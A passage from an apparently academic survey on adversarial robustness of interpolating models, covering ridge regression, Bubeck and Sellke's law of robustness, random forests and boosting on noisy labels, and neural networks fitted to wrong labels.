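| 1,000 | 10⁶ | 0.002 | 10 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 10⁸ | 0.0002 | 32 | 3.2 |
| 100,000 | 10¹⁰ | 0.00002 | 100 | 10 |

Hao and Zhang's first theorem shows that, in the limit of such a sequence, the standard risk goes to zero while the adversarial risk divided by r² grows without limit. The adversarial risk therefore grows without limit at any fixed radius r, however small. The theorem allows the noise variance to shrink as n grows, but only more slowly than T/n.

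Without noise, the weights stay small because the exact fit is the projection of the true weight vector onto the span of the training inputs, and a projection is never longer than the original vector. In the example, ‖ŵ‖ would be just under 1, so a change of 0.1 in the input could move the output by at most 0.1. Hao and Zhang conclude that fitting the noise, rather than exact fitting alone, causes the vulnerability.

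One remedy is ridge regression, which penalises large weights. It adds a constant c to each diagonal entry of XXᵀ in the formula for ŵ, so the model no longer fits every label. This works well in the first version of the example.

| Added constant c | Standard risk | Weight norm | Output change at r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact fit) | 0.0021 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.0016 | 5.1 | 0.51 |
| 30 | 0.0025 | 2.7 | 0.27 |
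| 90 | 0.0091 | 1.4 | 0.14 |

Setting c to 10 halves the slope and also lowers the standard risk. Setting it to 30 cuts the slope by almost three quarters and reduces accuracy very little.

Hao and Zhang's second theorem identifies problems where, for every ridge regression penalty, either the standard risk becomes arbitrarily many times larger than that of the exact fit, or the adversarial risk divided by r² grows without limit. The theorem requires that neither the feature variances nor the true weights fall off too quickly. The worked example doesn't meet this condition because all of the true weight is on one feature. Hao and Zhang acknowledge that in such cases one can drop the weak features, but argue that people rarely know which ones to drop.

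A ridge estimate could also still become accurate, only more slowly than the exact fit. The trade-off compares its standard risk with the exact fit's risk, which is shrinking to zero. One of Hao and Zhang's two examples of problems that meet the condition has e^(n^(3/4)) features for n training examples, or about 10⁷⁷ when n is 1,000.

### Exact fits to correct labels

An exact fit with small weights is not necessarily the most robust choice, even when the labels are correct. In *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) studied linear regression with correct labels, independent Gaussian features of variance 1 and a true weight vector of length 1. Their attacker could change inputs only in directions perpendicular to the true weights, so the true output never changed. When there were more features than examples, ridge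 regression had a lower adversarial risk than the exact fit.

The cause is that there are fewer examples than features, so the exact fit recovers only the projection of the true weights onto the span of the training inputs. This projection is shorter than the true weight vector and has a component perpendicular to it, which the attacker exploits. A ridge penalty shrinks the whole vector, but it reduces the perpendicular component faster than it increases the error along the true direction. On unaltered inputs the two errors count equally, and the best penalty is zero. Under attack the perpendicular error counts for more, so some penalty helps.

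Donhauser and colleagues derived an exact formula for adversarial risk when n and d are large, and simulations with 1,000 examples matched it closely. With four times as many features as examples and r = 0.4, the formula gives an adversarial risk of 1.02 for the exact fit and 0.96 for the best ridge estimate, compared with 1 for predicting 0 everywhere. The standard risk is 0.75 for the exact fit and 0.82 for the ridge estimate, so the penalty makes predictions on unchanged inputs somewhat less accurate. Label noise with a variance of 0.2 raises the exact fit's adversarial risk to 1.15.

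Without noise, the harm is limited. The sideways part is at most half as long as the true weight vector, so an attack of length 0.4 moves the output by at most 0.2. Hao and Zhang call this effect mild because their result concerns slopes that grow without bound.

Donhauser and colleagues trained linear classifiers against attacks, using 1,000 examples with 8,000 features. When they flipped enough training labels to make an exact fit under attack impossible, the adversarial risk fell, though a well-chosen ridge penalty reduced it more. According to *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026), Chen and colleagues showed in 2023 that robustly trained linear classifiers can overfit benignly under moderate attacks.

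### How many weights a smooth fit needs

The linear model in the example has a thousand times more weights than examples, yet it is steep. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, showed that a smooth fit to noisy labels generally takes far more weights than that. Their law of robustness applies to any model whose mean squared training error is below the noise variance σ² by at least a margin ε. With high probability, its Lipschitz constant is at least

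(ε/σ) · √(nd/M)

up to constants and logarithmic factors. Fitting n labels takes about n weights, but fitting them with a bounded slope takes about nd.

The theorem assumes that the labels lie between −1 and 1 and contain real noise, and that the model's output depends smoothly on M weights of reasonable size. The inputs, scaled to a length of about 1, must also satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any function with slope at most L stays within about L/√d of its average value on almost all inputs. Gaussian inputs and uniform inputs on a sphere have this property. The theorem also allows inputs from a mixture of several such distributions.

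The proof is simplest for an exact fit to random labels of −1 and 1. By isoperimetry, a function with slope at most L, chosen before seeing the data, is nearly constant on typical inputs, so its values there can be close to −1 or to 1 but not both. For one of the two labels, the function therefore gives the right value on a random input with probability at most about exp(−d/L²). Both labels occur often among n examples, so the function fits them all with probability at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with M weights can represent roughly exp(M) noticeably different functions, ignoring logarithms in the exponent. The probability that any of them fits is at most about exp(M − nd/L²), which is negligible unless L is at least about √(nd/M).

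In a linear model, M equals d, so the bound becomes √n however many features there are. Slopes this large do occur. In the worked example, dropping the strong feature and rescaling the inputs to length 1 raises the slope from 10 to about 32, which is √1,000.

A non-linear function could fit the same labels much more smoothly. Bubeck and Sellke show this by placing a bump at each training input. In the example, the training inputs are at least about 4.5 apart, so bumps of radius 2.2 do not overlap. One could take the true function and add a bump at each training input, as high as the label error there. The result fits every label with a slope of about 2.5, and a new input almost never lands on a bump. But specifying this function takes a million coordinates for each of the 1,000 bumps, or about a billion numbers (nd). For smaller models, Bubeck and Sellke first project the inputs onto fewer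 dimensions, and the resulting slopes match the law.

They also compared the law with experiments on MNIST, in a discussion they call "highly speculative". The 60,000 training images vary in perhaps 15 to 150 effective dimensions, so the law suggests that a smooth fit needs between one and ten million weights. In earlier experiments with adversarially trained networks, accuracy under attack jumped from 10% to 90% at about 200,000 weights and reached 95% at about three million. For ImageNet, the same reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion weights, compared with 0.1 to 1 billion in the robust networks of the time. Compressing a large trained network into a small one does not avoid this requirement, because the small network still has too few weights.

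A model's Lipschitz constant is its steepest slope anywhere, so a large constant does not show that typical inputs are vulnerable. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a model can fit the data exactly while being almost flat on average and steep only in very rare places. This cannot happen in a linear model, because its slope is the same everywhere.

### Extensions of the law

Later work has relaxed most of the assumptions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) dropped isoperimetry and proved that, for any distribution of inputs over a bounded region, the slope must be at least of order n^(1/d), however many weights the model has. The last section derived the same growth from the distance between neighbouring inputs. This bound is weak in high dimensions.

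Bubeck and Sellke's restriction on the size of the weights is necessary for networks with three or more layers. For two-layer networks, *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves the law without this restriction, up to one logarithmic factor. The proof covers ReLU and other piecewise-linear activation functions and settles most of an earlier conjecture by Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), Das and colleagues extended the law from squared error to a family of losses that includes those common in classification.

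Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, proved versions of the law for inputs with heavier tails, mixtures of very different inputs, models with several outputs, and inputs that depend on one another over time. The rate √(nd/M) still holds when inputs depend on one another over time, because the label errors remain independent.

For classifiers, *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg et al., 2026) replaces the Lipschitz constant with the distance from an input to the nearest change of class. According to Peter's summary, this distance averages at most about M/(n√d) for a classifier that fits all n labels, where M is now the logarithm of the number of available classifiers and is at least n. Unlike the steepest slope, this is an average over inputs, so it gives some information about typical ones.

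### Enough weights but no robustness

The law gives the number of weights that a smooth fit needs, but a model with that many weights may still be steep. Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, compared two simplified networks that have enough weights. They measured sensitivity, which is the length of a test input times the model's slope at that input. A robust model's sensitivity should stay bounded as the problem grows.

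The first model, random features, is a two-layer network that trains only its second layer and leaves the first at its random starting values. For most activation functions, its sensitivity grows at least as fast as n^(1/6), however many neurons it has, provided that n is much smaller than d^(3/2). The proof of this lower bound uses label noise. The second model is the neural tangent kernel of a two-layer network. If its activation function is even, giving the same output for z and −z, the sensitivity is at most of order √(nd/M), up to a logarithmic factor. This matches the law, so the model becomes robust once it has more than about nd weights.

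Simulations showed the same contrast between activation functions. With the even function z², sensitivity kept falling as the tangent-kernel model gained neurons, but with tanh, an S-shaped function that is not even, it levelled off at a value about ten times higher. The difference was still visible on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Hao and Zhang present their results as disproving a natural conjecture from Bubeck and Sellke's work, that extra weights together with benign overfitting would also improve robustness. Their linear theorem is weak evidence against the conjecture, because Bubeck and Sellke's law already implies that a linear model must be steep: it has at most d weights, far fewer than nd. Bombari and colleagues make the same point about linear regression.

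Hao and Zhang's result for neural networks is stronger evidence. They extended the theorem to the tangent kernel of a two-layer ReLU network with many more neurons than the square of the input dimension, and with more input dimensions than examples. Such a network has far more than nd weights, so the law allows a smooth fit. But gradient descent finds a fit whose standard risk vanishes while its adversarial risk, divided by r², grows without limit. The proof shows that the extra weights do not help because, with inputs of such high dimension, the kernel is nearly that of a linear model with a ridge penalty.

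This result shows that having enough weights does not guarantee robustness. Bubeck and Sellke claimed only that a smooth fit to noisy labels needs many weights, and this result does not contradict that. The result for even activation functions also shows that extra weights can help in a suitable model. Hao and Zhang's conditions are far from common practice. Their theorem needs more dimensions than examples, but CIFAR-10, for example, has 50,000 training images of only 3,072 numbers each.

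*Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) studies tangent kernels in a fixed number of dimensions. The adversarial risk of the minimum-norm exact fit again grows without limit as the number of examples increases, and running gradient descent long enough leads to the same failure. Adversarial risk also diverges for the peaked kernel of Haas and colleagues, although that kernel is accurate on random inputs.

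## Random forests and boosting: jumps in predicted probability

A decision tree's prediction is flat almost everywhere and changes only in jumps, whereas a linear model that fits noise is equally steep everywhere. The tree divides the input space into boxes, called leaves, through repeated splits that each compare one feature with a threshold. A new input gets the average label of the training examples in its leaf. A fully grown tree keeps splitting until all the labels in each leaf agree, so an example labelled 1 among 0s ends up in a leaf of its own. Moving an input across the boundary into that leaf changes the prediction from 0 to 1. An attack's success therefore depends on the size of the jump and the input's distance from it.

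A random forest averages hundreds of trees. Each tree trains on its own n random draws from the n training examples, with repeats allowed, and considers only a random subset of the features at each split. *Why do Random Forests Work?* (2024) treats the forest's prediction as a weighted average of the training labels. An example gets more weight at x if it often shares a leaf with x. A forest therefore resembles the distance-weighted neighbour rules, except that the trees determine which examples count as close.

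### A lone wrong label in 63% of the trees

One draw misses a given example with probability 1 − 1/n, so all n draws miss it with probability

(1 − 1/n)ⁿ ≈ 1/e ≈ 0.368

Each training example appears in about 63.2% of a random forest's bootstrap resamples. Suppose one example has a wrong label of 1 and all its neighbours have the correct label 0. At that input, the trees trained on the example predict 1, and the remaining 36.8% predict 0 because the nearby examples they trained on are all labelled 0. The forest's predicted probability is about 0.63. In a forest of 500 trees, about 316 predict 1, and the chance that fewer than half do is roughly one in a billion. The forest therefore fits the wrong label as a classifier, but its probability estimate does not interpolate the label, because the estimate is about 0.63 rather than 1.

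On a line with evenly spaced examples, the effect fades quickly with distance. The table assumes that trees split midway between neighbouring examples, as most software does.

| Distance from the wrong label, in gaps between examples | Predicted probability of class 1 |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.23 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 0.09 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 0.03 |

Just past the first midpoint, a tree predicts 1 only if its resample contains the wrong label but not the next example. The probability of this is 0.632 × 0.368 = 0.23. The estimate falls by 0.40 at the midpoint because every tree whose resample contains both examples splits there.

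Random split points remove this large jump. Belkin and colleagues consider two neighbouring examples on a line, labelled 0 and 1, and trees that each split at a random point between them. The share of trees that predict 1 at x is the share of split points between the example labelled 0 and x, which grows in proportion to x's distance from that example. With infinitely many trees, the average is a straight line, the same as triangulation gives in one dimension. With 500 trees, the average rises in steps of 0.002.

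With either kind of split, the forest misclassifies everything up to halfway to the next example, as the nearest-neighbour rule does. On a line, averaging the trees softens the probabilities but does not shrink the misclassified stretch.

### Why a second feature helps

With two features, different trees can isolate the same wrong label in different ways. Suppose half the trees enclose it between two vertical cuts and the other half between two horizontal cuts. Each tree that trained on the label then predicts 1 along a long, thin strip. The strips cross at the wrong label, where 63% of all trees predict 1. Elsewhere along either strip, only about 32% of trees predict 1, so the forest predicts class 0.

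Arnould, Boyer and Scornet (2022), in *Is interpolation benign for random forest regression?*, bounded the size of the region where a forest's prediction depends on a single training example, whichever trees the forest contains. If every tree uses all n examples and can split anywhere, the region's average volume in d dimensions is at most 1/n^(d−1) of the unit cube. With 1,000 examples, this limit is 0.1% in two dimensions and 0.0001% in three, but in one dimension it is the whole interval. Averaging trees cannot remove the noise inside this region, so the region must shrink to zero volume for the forest to approach the true mean.

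Arnould and colleagues proved that a simplified forest, which splits at the median of a randomly chosen feature, approaches the true mean as data increases, even though it fits every noisy label exactly. The guaranteed rate is very slow, because with three features, going from a thousand examples to a million only halves the part of the error bound that comes from noise. In their simulations, ordinary forests of 2,000 fully grown trees also became more accurate with more data, with or without resampling, but only those without resampling fitted the labels exactly.

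Peng and Yang's lower bound on adversarial risk therefore applies to a forest without resampling. Resampling reduces the error in the probability estimate. If p(x) is 0.1 throughout a region, the estimate at an example labelled 1 is about 0.67 with resampling and 1 without it, so the predicted class is wrong in both cases. The estimate is lower with resampling because the trees trained without the example predict 0.1 on average.

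### Forests and AdaBoost on noisy labels

Wyner, Olson and colleagues (2015) argue in *Explaining the Success of AdaBoost and Random Forests as Interpolating Classifiers* that these methods classify well because they fit every label. If the fit to a wrong label is very local, predictions nearby don't change, and averaging makes the fit even more local. They call such a fit "spiked-smooth".

AdaBoost builds trees one after another. After each tree, it gives more weight to the examples that the tree got wrong. If a tree's weighted error is 10%, those weights grow ninefold, and the tree's vote has weight ln 9, or about 2.2. A mislabeled example that the trees keep getting wrong gains weight until they isolate it. In an example from Wyner and colleagues, 1,000 rounds can be split into ten blocks of 100, each of which fits the training data exactly. The final classifier averages the ten blocks,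 much as a forest averages trees.

They tested the idea on data with no pattern to learn, where 20% of labels were wrong and the Bayes classifier gave every point the same label. With 400 examples in a square, the nearest-neighbour rule agreed with the Bayes classifier on 79% of the area, AdaBoost on 87% and a random forest on 94%. With 5,000 examples and 20 features, AdaBoost disagreed with the Bayes classifier on 14% of test points after nine rounds, 1.75% after 100 and 0.08% after 1,000. The forest disagreed with it on one test point in 10,000.

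Wyner and colleagues also ran a test that came closer to an attack. They placed a test point 0.1 away from each of the 1,000 mislabelled training points, in a random direction. The nearest-neighbour rule misclassified all of these test points. AdaBoost misclassified many more of them than of random test points, but the number kept falling as rounds were added. An attacker would choose the direction and could move an input all the way onto a mislabelled point, where AdaBoost still predicts the wrong label. However, a random input in this 20-dimensional cube is typically about 1 away from the closest mislabelled point, so a move of 0.1 would not reach one.

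Wrong labels also reduced ordinary accuracy only slightly on real data. One task was to tell nasal from oral vowels using five sound measurements. Flipping 100 of about 3,800 training labels raised the forest's test error from 9.4% to 10.0%, AdaBoost's from 9.0% to 10.2%, and the nearest-neighbour rule's from 10.5% to 12.6%. On five other datasets, flipping 5% of the labels raised the forest's error by 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points.

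These results are good evidence that forests and AdaBoost confine the influence of a wrong label. They are weaker evidence that exact fitting makes the methods accurate, because the comparisons also vary tree depth, and deeper trees can represent more complicated patterns.

### Good ranking, poor probabilities

To classify an input correctly, a model only needs to predict a probability on the correct side of 1/2. In *Making Sense of Random Forest Probabilities*, Olson and Wyner (2018) generated 1,000 examples with 50 features, of which only the first affected the true probability. That probability was 0.3 when the first feature was negative and 0.7 otherwise. A forest that considered 30 features at each split gave probabilities centred on 0.3 and 0.7, while one that considered a single random feature gave probabilities close to 0.5. Both reached the Bayes error of 30%, since 251 of 500 votes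 are enough to predict the more likely class.

AdaBoost's votes can imply probabilities that are too extreme. Wyner and colleagues cite examples in which these probabilities move towards 0 and 1 with more rounds of boosting, even though the predicted classes remain good.

*Understanding overfitting in random forest for probability estimation* (Barreñada, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) examines what this means for medical risk models. It compares forests with logistic regression, whose predicted probabilities change smoothly, on three sets of patient records. Each model's score is the chance that it correctly picks out the patient with a given outcome from a group containing one patient with each outcome.

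| Data | Score from guessing | Forest, training | Forest, test | Logistic, training | Logistic, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovarian tumours | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Brain injury | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Stroke | 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.41 |

Despite its near-perfect training scores, the forest did better than logistic regression on new tumour patients, though it did worse on the other two datasets. Maps of its predictions showed "spikes of probability" around training patients who had the outcome. Where many of these patients were close together, the spikes merged into a plateau that also held for new patients. Isolated spikes did not hold for new patients, because those with the outcome appeared elsewhere.

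Barreñada and colleagues then ran a simulation in which they knew the true probabilities. They created 48 artificial populations, varying the number and type of features, the correlation between them, the strength of the signal and how evenly it was spread. On average, 20% of people had the outcome. For each population they drew training sets of 200 or 4,000 people and grew 500 trees with a minimum leaf size of 2 or 20. This gave 192 scenarios, each with 1,000 training sets and a test set of 100,000 people.

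They measured ranking by the AUC, the probability that a random person with the outcome gets a higher predicted risk than a random person without it. The median training AUC was between 0.97 and 1 in most scenarios. On test data, the AUC was typically only 0.025 below that of the true probabilities, although the gap reached 0.13. The gap tended to be wider where the training AUC was closer to 1, with a median of 0.036 in scenarios with a training AUC of at least 0.99 and 0.013 in the others. The two groups also differ in sample size and features, so exact fitting may not explain the whole difference.

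The calibration slope measures whether predicted risks are too extreme or not extreme enough. A slope of 1 is ideal. If the slope is 0.5 and the predictions are otherwise unbiased, people with a predicted risk of 90% have an actual risk of 75%. With a slope of 2, people with a predicted risk of 75% have an actual risk of 90%. Median slopes ranged from 0.45 to 2.34 on test data and from 1.10 to 19.4 on training data. The training slopes were higher because a forest ranks its training examples almost perfectly, but resampling pulls the predictions away from 0 and 1. The training slope was almost useless for predicting the test slope, with a correlation of −0.11.

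The median squared error of the predicted probabilities was 0.008, or a typical error of about nine percentage points. Many such errors have little or no effect on the AUC. Halving every predicted risk would leave it unchanged, and a narrow spike in predicted risk affects it only if a test patient falls within the spike.

### Decisions at a threshold

A decision rule can be very sensitive to errors that barely affect the ranking. If a clinic refers everyone with a predicted risk above 10%, an error of nine points can make it refer a patient whose true risk is 2% or miss one whose true risk is 18%.

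The threshold also determines which wrong labels can change the decision. With resampling, a lone 1 among 0s gets a probability of about 0.63, and a lone 0 among 1s gets about 0.37. Both change the decision at a threshold of 0.5. At 0.1, the lone 0 no longer does, but the lone 1 changes it for more of the surrounding inputs. In the example on a line, the estimate stays above 0.1 for a full gap on either side of the wrong label, twice as far as it stays above 0.5. At thresholds above 0.63, only a lone 0 can change the decision. A clinic with a low threshold is therefore affected more by healthy patients wrongly recorded as ill than by the opposite mistake.

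### Attacks on tree ensembles

*Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (2026) describes early work by Kantchelian and colleagues showing that small, carefully chosen changes to an input can make both random forests and boosted trees misclassify it. They searched for such changes using a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. A yes-or-no variable for each split records which side the input falls on, and the solver looks for the smallest change that alters the predicted class. If the solver runs to completion and finds no such change within distance r of the input, no adversarial example exists within that distance.

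Recent measurements differ on how vulnerable tree ensembles are. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) tested detectors of hostile network traffic. At the largest perturbation reported, a random forest caught 99.8% of altered attacks. XGBoost, a widely used boosting program in which each new tree corrects the remaining errors of the earlier ones, caught 99.3%. An exact search confirmed that the detectors were robust to the permitted changes, but the paper does not establish why. The data were a corrected version of a standard collection, so few wrong labels may have remained. Showing that this contributed to the detectors' robustness would require a comparison with uncorrected data.

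*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) found that XGBoost was highly susceptible to a random search guided by the model's output scores, on different security datasets. An attack that estimates gradients did much less damage, as expected for a function that is flat between jumps.

Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, measured how large an input change must be to cut a random forest's accuracy by a tenth. On census, credit and fraud data, smaller changes were enough when the trees were deeper. On a small radar dataset, depth had no clear effect, and beyond a certain point neither did adding trees. Deeper trees fit more wrong labels, which would explain the pattern, but they also divide the input space more finely when every label is correct.

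The closest evidence on the role of labels is in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* by Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025). They searched near 2,200 test points and found 258 cases in which a small change altered the class predicted by a published tree ensemble. They then compared the labels of the training examples within the same distance.

| Training examples within reach | Cases |
|---|---|
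| At least two, with different labels | 35 |
| At least two, all with the same label | 137 |
| Fewer than two | 86 |

Nearby labels disagreed in only 14% of cases, and even there the disagreement may reflect a real class boundary. Disagreement should be common if wrong labels right beside the attacked inputs caused most of the changes. Wrong labels could still be a cause, because a single wrong label within reach falls under "fewer than two". Leaves can also be long strips, so a wrong label may change predictions well beyond the attacker's range.

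Chandra and colleagues also trained XGBoost to predict whether a breast mass is malignant. As one measure of cell shape increased slightly and the other features stayed fixed, the predicted probability dropped sharply and then jumped back up. Three oncologists independently judged this to be an anomaly. A mislabelled patient could produce such a drop, but so could a chance arrangement of splits in the trees.

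There is little direct evidence that wrong labels make tree ensembles vulnerable. None of these studies compares the same ensemble trained with and without deliberately flipped labels by running an exact attack search on both. Wyner and colleagues flipped labels but did not search for the worst nearby input.

### What the remedies cost

Larger leaves dilute a wrong label. Each example appears once per resample on average, so if every leaf holds 20 draws, a lone 1 among 0s raises the predicted probability to about 0.05 instead of 0.63. A correct but isolated 1 gets the same 0.05. In simulations by Barreñada and colleagues, forests with a minimum leaf size of 20 generally ranked cases better, with a higher test AUC, than those with a minimum of 2. But the true probabilities in those simulations followed smooth logistic curves, which suit large leaves. The best leaf size also varied between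 datasets. When they tuned it on the patient data, it was 0.1% of the data for ovarian tumours, 2.1% for brain injury and 3.9% for stroke.

Smaller resamples should also help. If each tree draws fewer than about 0.69n examples with repeats allowed, a given example appears in fewer than half of the trees' samples, and the other trees outvote a lone wrong label. The 0.69n threshold comes from the same calculation as the 63.2%. Barreñada and colleagues left the effect of resample size on accuracy to later work.

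Using shallower trees can make boosting less accurate. A stump is a tree with one split, so a sum of stumps adds a separate effect for each feature. In a square, such a sum can fit a wrong label only by lowering the score along its whole row and column. Wyner and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that errs wherever an affected row crosses an affected column, often far from any wrong label. With 25% of labels wrong, these crossings make up 6.25% of the square, however many examples there are. In their simulation with five features, boosted stumps disagreed with the Bayes classifier on 14.1% of test points and deep trees on 11.6%. On the vowel data, test error fell steadily as the boosted trees became deeper.

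Robust splitting chooses a tree's thresholds on the assumption that an attacker could push nearby examples across them, so isolating a single example in a very narrow leaf brings little benefit. Gerlach and colleagues found that two kinds of forest built this way, GROOT and Robust RF, gave the best accuracy under attack for their training time. Such models typically lose some accuracy on unaltered inputs and take longer to train. Treant, a more computationally demanding splitting method, often failed to finish training, tuning and verification within 48 hours on datasets of 10,000 examples. The methods that trained efficiently and performed well tended to take the longest to verify exactly.

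Training on altered examples also helps somewhat. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, adding altered examples equal to 25% of the training set raised XGBoost's robustness score on one network-traffic dataset by 0.075 against the attack used to create them, and by 0.045 and 0.081 against two other attacks.

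## Neural networks trained on wrong labels

Sanyal and colleagues ran an experiment on neural networks that has not been done for tree ensembles. They flipped a chosen share of the training labels, trained networks until they fitted every label, and then searched near each test image for an input that the network misclassifies. The networks became much more vulnerable as the share of wrong labels rose. It is less clear how wrong labels cause this, because the attacks succeed far from any mislabelled image. Networks trained on correct labels are also easy to fool, so wrong labels cannot be the only cause.

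### Two digits under heavy noise

The simplest test used two MNIST images, a 0 and a 1. Sanyal and colleagues made 4,000 training examples by copying one image or the other and adding independent Gaussian noise to every pixel. They flipped a fraction q of the labels and trained a network with four fully connected layers, aiming for zero training error. They then attacked it with projected gradient descent, a standard method that repeatedly moves the input in the direction that raises the loss and pulls it back if it exceeds the permitted limit. The attack took 400 steps and could change each pixel by at most 64/255, about a quarter of the range from black to white.

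The outcome depended on the amount of pixel noise. With very little pixel noise, all copies of a digit were nearly identical, so the network could not give some of them a different label. Training error stayed high, while test error and adversarial error stayed low. With more pixel noise, the network could distinguish the copies and fitted every label. Test error rose with q, and adversarial error rose faster. When the pixel noise had a variance of 1, test error stayed close to zero over a range of values of q at which adversarial error had already risen sharply.

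Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2022) proved in *Benign Overfitting without Linearity* that a two-layer network trained by gradient descent can fit its training labels exactly, even when a constant fraction of them are corrupted, and still reach the best test error that any method can guarantee, provided the two classes are well separated.

Sanyal and colleagues saw the same pattern on the full MNIST collection. They gave random labels to a fraction of the training images, so about one in ten of those labels was still correct by chance. The network had four convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, and two fully connected layers. After 60 epochs of training, they attacked it with input changes, using several limits on the size of the change. Adversarial error rose sharply with the share of random labels, while test error rose much more slowly.

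Sanyal and colleagues examined where the altered images ended up in the last hidden layer of the two-digit network, whose values the network uses to compute its answer. They projected these values onto the two directions of greatest variation. Altered 0s that the network classified as 1s typically lay close to training 0s mislabelled as 1s. They take this as support for their theorem, in which an attacker moves an input towards a mislabelled example that the network has fitted.

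Measured in pixel values, though, the mislabelled examples are much farther from a test image than the attacker can move it. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as the attack limit suggests, two copies with noise of variance 1 usually differ by more than 3 in at least one pixel, about twelve times the change the attacker is allowed. The attack produces an image that the network represents much like a mislabelled example, even though their pixels differ widely. Likewise, an attacker could fool the linear model with a million weak features using an input far from any training input.

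### Why networks fit wrong labels last

After 20 training iterations, the two-digit network separated the correctly labelled examples well but had not fitted the wrong labels. Attacks on it succeeded much less often then than at iteration 160, when it had fitted the wrong labels too.

A small calculation shows why a network takes longer to fit wrong labels. Suppose 1,000 training images look much alike and 100 of them have the wrong label. Under the usual loss for classifiers, each example pushes the network's output towards its own label with a strength equal to the gap between 1 and the probability the network gives that label. If the correct class starts with a probability of 0.5, the 900 correct examples push towards it with a total strength of 450, and the 100 wrong ones push away with a total strength of 50. Features that all the images share, such as the shape of the digit, change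 all 1,000 predictions together, so the network first uses them to predict the majority label. When the probability reaches 0.9, both groups push with a total strength of 90, so the shared features cannot lower the loss any further. After that, the network can lower the loss only by using features that distinguish individual images, such as the exact pixel noise in one of them. Each of these features helps with only one image in 1,000, so the network learns them slowly.

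Stopping training early leaves most wrong labels unfitted, which Sanyal and colleagues suggest is why it has worked as a defence. But longer training also changes a network in other ways, so the timing alone does not prove that the wrong labels cause the vulnerability. The same doubt applies to Peng and Yang's fuel-consumption network. The comparison across noise rates is better evidence because the labels vary while the training method stays the same.

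### Human mistakes and random flips

People do not mislabel pictures at random. Paleka and Sanyal tested whether this affects vulnerability, using versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) in which each label was the majority choice of three people. About 9% of these labels were wrong in CIFAR-10 and about 40% in CIFAR-100. They trained ResNet-34, a convolutional network with 34 layers, to fit exactly the original labels, the human labels, and labels with uniform noise at the same rate as the human mistakes. They then ran the same gradient attack on all three.

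On both datasets, uniform label noise made the network more vulnerable than human labeling mistakes did. On CIFAR-10, the network that fit the human mistakes was almost as robust as the one trained on the original labels.

Paleka and Sanyal's explanation is that people tend to mislabel unusual pictures, which have few others near them. They checked this with memorisation scores, which measure how much a network's loss on an example rises if the network trains without it. The loss hardly changes for an ordinary photograph of a cat, because the network can learn what it needs from other cats, but it may rise a lot for a cat in a strange pose. In CIFAR-10, the images that people had mislabelled had higher scores than the average for their class. This fits the earlier result that wrong labels on rare inputs need not make many other inputs vulnerable. The higher scores support the explanation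 only if they come from networks trained on the original labels, because a wrongly labelled example gets a high score when no other example supports its label.

Human mistakes may also be easier to fit than random ones. Someone who labels a blurred cat "dog" has confused two similar classes, so the network may need to shift its boundary only slightly to fit that label. A random flip may label a ship "horse", which may require a larger shift. The experiment does not separate this explanation from the one about rare pictures.

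In the CIFAR-10 experiment, switching to labels with 9% human mistakes barely changed the network's robustness, although it could have fallen, as it did with uniform noise. The original labels presumably contain far fewer mistakes, so those mistakes are unlikely to be the main reason ordinary CIFAR-10 networks are vulnerable.

### Errors that spread away from the data

The covering theorem cannot explain these measurements, because the networks were vulnerable with far fewer training examples than the theorem requires. Each wrong label must therefore make a network more vulnerable than merely fitting that label exactly would.

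Paleka and Sanyal attribute this to inductive bias, a learning method's tendency to produce some of the functions that fit the data rather than others. They illustrate it with inputs that lie on a horizontal line in a plane, where the attacker can also move an input upwards. One possible classifier fits the wrong labels by making errors only at the mislabelled points. Another assigns the label 1 to a T-shaped region at each point wrongly labelled 1. The thin stem of the T stands on the mislabelled point, and its wide bar lies above the line at a height the attacker can reach. The T meets the line at a single point, so the classifier is still right about almost every unaltered input, but an attacker can push any input below the bar up into it.

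Suppose a stretch of the line has length 1 and correct label 0, but five points in it are wrongly labeled 1, and r = 0.001. A classifier that errs only at those five points exposes 0.002 of the line around each, or 1% in total. If each T has a bar that extends 0.05 to either side, and the bars do not overlap, the five expose 50%. The wrong labels and the standard risk are the same in both cases.

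Paleka and Sanyal proved a theorem for training sets of about 1/q examples, which contain only a handful of wrong labels. In this setting, some exact fit of the first kind has an adversarial risk that shrinks in proportion to r, while the risk of every exact fit of the second kind stays above a fixed level. The wide bars are part of their definition of the second kind, so the theorem shows what such a bias would do, but not whether networks have it.

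A small experiment tested for the bias with 50 points in three dimensions. The first coordinate determined the class, the second varied moderately and the third hardly varied. A network with 1,000 hidden neurons fit all the labels exactly, including the 10% that had been flipped. Shifting the inputs by 0.04 in the third direction made the network put almost all of them in one class, and the opposite shift made it put almost all of them in the other. An attacker could therefore change practically any prediction with a shift of 0.04, although most of the input space was farther than that from any mislabelled point. Three separate runs gave the same pattern.

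A likely reason is that correctly labelled points surround each mislabelled one in the first two coordinates, so the tiny differences in the third are a convenient way to tell them apart. Using those differences requires large weights, which make the output change steeply in a direction where the data barely vary. The linear model fitted noise with its weak features in the same way.

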